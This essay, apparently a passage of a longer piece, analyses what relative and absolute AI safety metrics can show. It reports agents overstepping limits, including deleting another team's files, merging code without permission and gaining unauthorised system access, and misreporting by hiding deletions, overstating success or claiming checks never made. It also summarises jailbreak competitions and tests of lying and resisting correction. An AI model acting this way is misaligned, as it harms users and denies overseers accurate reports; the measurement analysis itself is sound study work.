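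Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve. Loss measures a model after pretraining, when it has learned only to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Kaplan therefore sets loss beside Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Its values are not directly comparable with Epoch's, because Anthropic also uses internal benchmarks. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

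| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Loss doesn't rank models with different amounts of reinforcement learning in the same order as the benchmarks do. GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss but scores 12 points below o3. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 have almost the same loss, but their index values are 130, 133 and 140.

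Each company measures loss on its own code, so the levels can't be compared between companies. According to oaoage, Kaplan thinks the slopes can still be compared. This assumes that a fall of 0.01 on OpenAI's code represents as much progress as a fall of 0.01 on Anthropic's, which may not be true if one company's code is more repetitive. A company can also change its figure by adjusting the training data or the format of the test.

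Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit has to separate more capable models from less capable ones, even if the measure's steps aren't equal, and loss can fail to do that. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through, while a limit of 140 on Anthropic's index would have stopped o3 and let GPT-4.5 through. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss could push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be a more dangerous way to make models more capable.

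Kaplan proposes tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research together. Using an index like Anthropic's for overall capability means assuming that its benchmarks represent the abilities that matter and that their difficulty curves have the right shape. The shape of the curves matters less for a limit than for a claim about acceleration, because a different curve would rarely change whether a model exceeds the limit. The choice of benchmarks matters more. If a company's index left out the skills that make a model dangerous, a model could acquire them without its score getting any closer to the limit.

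## What relative readings can support about safety

Developers and evaluators often announce safety results as comparisons. A new model may be its developer's safest yet, or it may cheat less often than its rivals. Readers can take such an announcement to mean any of three things:

- Model A is safer than model B.
- Model A's failure rate is below a stated level.
- The total harm from AI will fall.

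Relative data can show that model A is safer than model B if both faced the same situations. To show that A fails rarely enough in a given kind of use, we need to know its actual failure rate in that use. To show that the total harm AI systems cause over a given period will fall, we also need to know how often people will use the model and how severe its failures will be.

### Fewer failures per session but more in total

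These numbers combine by multiplication:

total harm = number of sessions × failures per session × average harm per failure

As an illustration, with invented figures, take a developer that replaces its old model with a safer one:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per 10,000 sessions | 1 | 0.4 |
| Sessions a year | 100 million | 400 million |
| Failures a year | 10,000 | 16,000 |

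The new model fails 60% less often, but the number of failures rises by 60% because people use it four times as much. The number would have fallen only if use had grown by less than a factor of 2.5. A reader who knew that the failure rate fell by 60% and that use at most doubled could conclude that the number of failures fell by at least 20%.

Failures also differ in severity. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the AI security company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A count of failures gives this deletion the same weight as a harmless shortcut. In the illustration, total harm would fall despite the 60% increase in failures if the average failure became more than 37.5% less harmful.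 Total harm could also rise by much more than 60% if people trusted the new model with more important work.

Whether total failures rose or fell also depends on which products are counted. If the extra 300 million sessions came from a rival product that failed once in 10,000 sessions, failures across the two products fell from 40,000 to 16,000, even though the developer's own total rose.

Counts of real incidents have the opposite gap, because they give a total without the number of uses. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) cites 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than the year before, and the 2025 count passed that number before the year ended. If AI use grew by more than 56% in 2024 and people reported incidents just as readily, the rate per use fell.

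### From harmlessness votes to failure rates

An early way to measure safety was to ask people which of two answers was worse. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers try to provoke harmful answers from Anthropic's models and choose the more harmful of two. They trained models on these choices and compared them using Elo scores for harmlessness. As with arena scores, one model could score higher than another whether both gave dangerous answers almost never or constantly.

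Developers now more often report how frequently a model fails on a set of test requests, but some newer measures are purely comparative. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues) has AI models judge one another on a value such as kindness. Each model's score is an average of the ratings it receives, weighted by the scores of the models that gave them. The scores would still satisfy this rule if they were all multiplied by the same number, so only the ratios between them carry information. If all the models became kinder by the same amount, their scores could stay the same.

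A developer can also publish a comparison and absolute rates for the same model. In November 2025, Anthropic called Claude Opus 4.5 the most robustly aligned model it had released, meaning roughly that it behaved most reliably as intended. Its system card, the report on the model's safety tests, included absolute rates. In one test of resistance to attack, the attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with up to ten and 63.0% with up to 100. A company deciding whether to let the model read its email can use those figures, whereas "most robustly aligned" helps it only to choose among Anthropic's models. But the figures cover only part of the claim, since alignment also includes how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it.

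### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Relative data can support the claim that A is safer than B better than absolute data can, because some errors affect both models equally. Suppose A fails 6% of the time and B fails 9%, and an AI judge misses a third of each model's failures. The measured rates will be 4% and 6%, both too low, but B's rate will still be 1.5 times A's.

Petrova and Burden tested 24 models on the same 904 scenarios, which pressured them to lie, manipulate or resist correction. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 to 5 and counted 4 or more as a pass. Pass rates ran from 42.8% for Mistral Large 3 to 90.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. On a sample of 50 scenarios, the judge and human raters agreed 70% of the time on whether a result was a pass, a failure or borderline. Agreement is probably higher overall, because that sample contained many borderline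 cases. Still, the evidence that Claude 4.5 Sonnet behaves better than Mistral Large 3 is much stronger than the evidence that it passes exactly 90% of the time.

Using the same scenarios for every model also reduces sampling error in the gap between models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed about 90 scenarios and GPT-5.2 about 117, a gap of three percentage points. If each model had faced its own random set of 904 scenarios, the standard error of that gap would be about 1.5 points. If both models faced the same 904 and 60 of the scenarios were failed by both, it would be about 1 point, because a scenario that both models fail doesn't affect the gap.

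Errors that affect one model more than another don't cancel out when the two are compared. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined a customer-service test on which a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points. The general agent often ended conversations in a way that never triggered grading, so the software graded only about half of its conversations and recorded the rest as failures. Grading the ungraded half by the test's own rule closed the gap. A safety test with the same fault could rank a well-behaved agent below a worse one. Liu suggests publishing the share of runs that were graded, which would have exposed the problem.

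Two evaluators can also mean different things by "safer". Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. If such an index were a simple average, a model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 85. If it then answered 90% of harmless requests while still refusing 90% of harmful ones, its score would rise to 90. The model would be more useful, but it would help with as many harmful requests as before.

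### Arena's two safety leaderboards

In October 2026, Arena introduced its Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions with AI agents. According to Arena's changelog, the index covers failures such as unauthorised actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion". In its summary of the results, Arena lists GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models and reports that alignment is improving across generations. It also warns that even the best models sometimes delete files without permission or claim to have made checks they never made. Their failure rates are therefore above zero, but the summary doesn't give them.

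The earlier Agent Arena scores measured effects against the pool average. If the Alignment Index works the same way, Arena can still support its claim about generations, because old and new models are on the same leaderboard. But readers couldn't tell from the scores how often either generation deletes files.

Even published rates would be imprecise for rare failures. The 90,000 sessions come to about 3,300 per model, so a model that deletes files without permission once in 1,000 sessions would do so only three or four times. Another model with the same underlying rate might have twice as many deletions by chance.

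Arena does publish rates on a separate agent safety leaderboard, which it launched on 3 December 2026. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how it works. Arena selected 735 requests from 180,000 real conversations. The requests involved cyberattacks, fraud or invasions of privacy, and an agent ought to refuse them. Arena gave each request to 15 models with published weights, five times per model, in a sandbox without internet access. Another AI system judged whether the agent had helped.

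| | Complied, share of runs | Complied at least once in five runs, share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | about 15% | 28.8% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 44.2% | 68.3% |

Inkling 2 Small had the lowest rate, at 3.6% of runs. The rates show that Inkling is safer than MiniMax on these requests and that neither model's rate is close to zero.

The share of runs in which a model complies only loosely bounds how often repeated requests succeed. With an average of 15% per run, the share of requests that succeeded at least once in five runs could have been anywhere from 15%, if models always complied with the same requests, to 75%, if no request succeeded twice. For MiniMax, five independent runs would have given about 95%. The actual figure was 68.3%, which indicates that MiniMax refuses some requests consistently and complies with others.

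Arena calls this leaderboard a preview and hasn't yet tested models with private weights, such as Claude and GPT. Nobody in the sandbox argued with an agent after it refused. The rates also depend on how Arena counts, because in 29.5% of cases a model took some action before it refused.

### How hard did the attackers try?

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) uses a headline that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are "far less likely to cheat". This is a relative claim, but the results behind it are rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the share was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

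The ratio between those two rates is about 78, but it is sensitive to small changes in the lower rate. An average of 0.8% could come from an agent that cheats in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24. If it cheated in two fifths of its runs on that scenario, its average would be 1.6% and the ratio would halve, but GPT-6.2 Astra would still have cheated in fewer than 2% of runs.

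When people are trying to make a model fail, its failure rate also depends on their skill and persistence. In the largest public competition of this kind up to 2025, participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents in 44 realistic situations, and more than 60,000 of the attacks made an agent break its rules. Zou, Lin and colleagues report in *Security challenges in AI agent deployment* that nearly all the agents broke their rules for most of the behaviours tested within 10 to 100 attempts.

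About one attack in 30 succeeded. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025), a talk from the end of that year, reported one violation per 25 chats and also an attack success rate of 100%. These figures don't conflict. If each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within ten attempts 29% of the time and within 100 attempts 97% of the time. The agents look fairly safe per attack, but they offered almost no protection against an attacker who could keep trying.

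A lower success rate in a later competition could mean that agents had improved or that the participants were less skilled. LMSYS (2024), the group that started Chatbot Arena, dealt with this in a game in which players tried to make AI models misbehave. It estimated the players' skill along with the models' resistance:

log-odds that the player succeeds = player's skill − model's resistance − prompt's difficulty

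This is a Bradley–Terry model with players and AI models as opponents, so it adjusts each AI model's score for the skill of the players it faced. But if every player's skill and every AI model's resistance rose by 1, the success rates would stay the same, so the scores can't show whether AI models are becoming harder to break.

Saved attacks can help in the same way as saved prompts. Zou and colleagues collected the most effective attacks from the competition into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. Rerunning it each year would keep the attacks the same. But real attackers adapt, and Zou warned in the talk that tests with fixed attacks give a false sense of security. Even if the old attacks succeeded less often each year, new ones might still work.

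Another approach is to measure the attackers' effort in money. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to see what it would cost to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Dollars have a true zero, and a model's cost doesn't depend on which other models FAR.AI tested. Like a perfect score on a benchmark, though, withstanding the attacks gives only a lower bound on a model's strength. The cost of breaking a model will also fall if attackers' tools get cheaper.

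### Failures during real work

Tests with attackers don't show how often agents misbehave for ordinary users. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions from a public dataset and from the research organisation Transluce's own work. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading checks on its work, such as merging code without permission, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success.

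These are absolute rates, but they can't support a claim that A is safer than B. Each model in the study worked on a different, non-random set of sessions, so one with a higher rate may just have had harder jobs. The rates also may not apply to other users. One person's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe cases of evading checks, possibly because that person had given the agents unusually detailed rules. Many other sessions contained no checks to evade, so the rate among sessions with checks must have been higher than 2%.

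An AI judge identified the cases, and its errors matter more when failures are rare. The rate it reports is

reported rate = true rate × share of real cases it catches + (1 − true rate) × share of other sessions it wrongly flags

If the judge flags 1.9% of sessions as severe, catches between 70% and 100% of severe cases, and wrongly flags at most 1% of non-severe sessions, the true rate is between 0.9% and 2.7%. If it could wrongly flag 1.9% of non-severe sessions, the true rate could be zero. Zhang used a second AI model to argue against each severe finding, which should keep wrong flags low, and the researchers read the disputed cases. They also found that omissions were harder to detect than false statements, so the judge probably missed some omissions.

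Developers can search their own records on a larger scale. In 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, about one per 47,000 transcripts, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth in a set of transcripts the scan had missed, so it is safest to treat a count like this as a lower bound.

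The UK's AI Security Institute reported a far higher rate for a similar problem. In 10 of its 122 test runs (8%), agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet (吕, 2026, *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控*). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, so 8% is not an estimate for the public versions of these models. It also counted any unauthorised action, not only access to someone else's system. Of the 19 separate incidents, 17 involved Claude Mythos 5 and two GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts alone don't show which model was safer, because they also depend on how many of the 122 runs used each model.

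### Marginal risk and a moving baseline

Decisions to release a model often depend on its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to that already posed by existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed this standard for models with published weights. If a model's instructions for making something dangerous are no more useful than a web search, its marginal risk is small even if the instructions are accurate.

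A relative reading of safety depends on which tools count as already existing. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets one of its thresholds for biological and chemical risk by comparing the help a model gives a novice with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would do so only if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would announce the change.

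If the baseline is instead whatever is already public, it moves with each release. Suppose developers release a model whenever it raises the risk of some harm by no more than 10% over the models already available. After ten releases, the risk could be 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times its original level, even though each developer could truthfully report a marginal increase of no more than 10%.

The reports do bound the total rise if we know how many releases there were, since ten increases of at most 10% each compound to no more than a factor of 2.6. But the bound soon becomes too wide to use, reaching a factor of about 117 after fifty releases, which several companies together could make in a year or two. It also wouldn't hold if the tests missed small increases, because a developer can't promise to stay below 10% if its tests don't detect rises of less than 20%.

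There is a good case for judging a release by its marginal risk, because a developer's decision can change only what happens as a result of the release. If an equally dangerous model is already free to download, keeping a new one private may protect almost nobody while denying users its benefits. Judging the new model by total risk would count harm that would happen anyway.

I find no flaw in that reasoning for a single decision, but a policy governs many decisions, and each one changes the baseline for the next.

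With a fixed baseline and a limit of 1.5 times the original risk, four successive 10% increases in risk would pass, but a fifth would not. A developer can publish comparisons against both baselines, since the fixed one shows how far the risk has risen and the moving one shows how much a particular release would add.

### Bounds that a careful report could state

Suppose a developer announces only that its new model fails 60% less often per session than its old one. Modest outside information, added one piece at a time, would let a careful report state more:

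| Outside information | What the report could state |
|---|---|
| Both models faced the same realistic tests | The new model fails less often in situations like those tested |
| An audit put the old model's rate between 0.5 and 2 failures per 10,000 sessions | The new model's rate is between 0.2 and 0.8 per 10,000 |
| Use grew by a factor of between 2 and 3 | Failures per year are between 0.8 and 1.2 times their old number |
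| The average harm per failure changed by at most a factor of 1.25 either way | Total harm is between 0.64 and 1.5 times its old level |

The audit supports the claim that the new model fails less than once in 10,000 sessions, but not that it fails less than once in 20,000. To support the first claim with 95% confidence by testing the new model directly, the developer would need about 30,000 sessions without a failure, because 10,000 failure-free sessions would rule out only rates above about 3 per 10,000.

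Every row after the first depends on the 60% reduction holding in real use. If the real reduction is anywhere from 50% to 70%, the new model's rate is between 0.15 and 1 per 10,000, and failures per year are between 0.6 and 1.5 times the old number.

Growth in use is the easiest of these ranges to narrow, since a developer can count its own sessions. If it found that use had exactly doubled, failures per year would be between 0.6 and 1.0 times the old number, so they would not have risen even if the real reduction was only 50%. Total harm could still have risen by up to a quarter if the average failure had become more severe.
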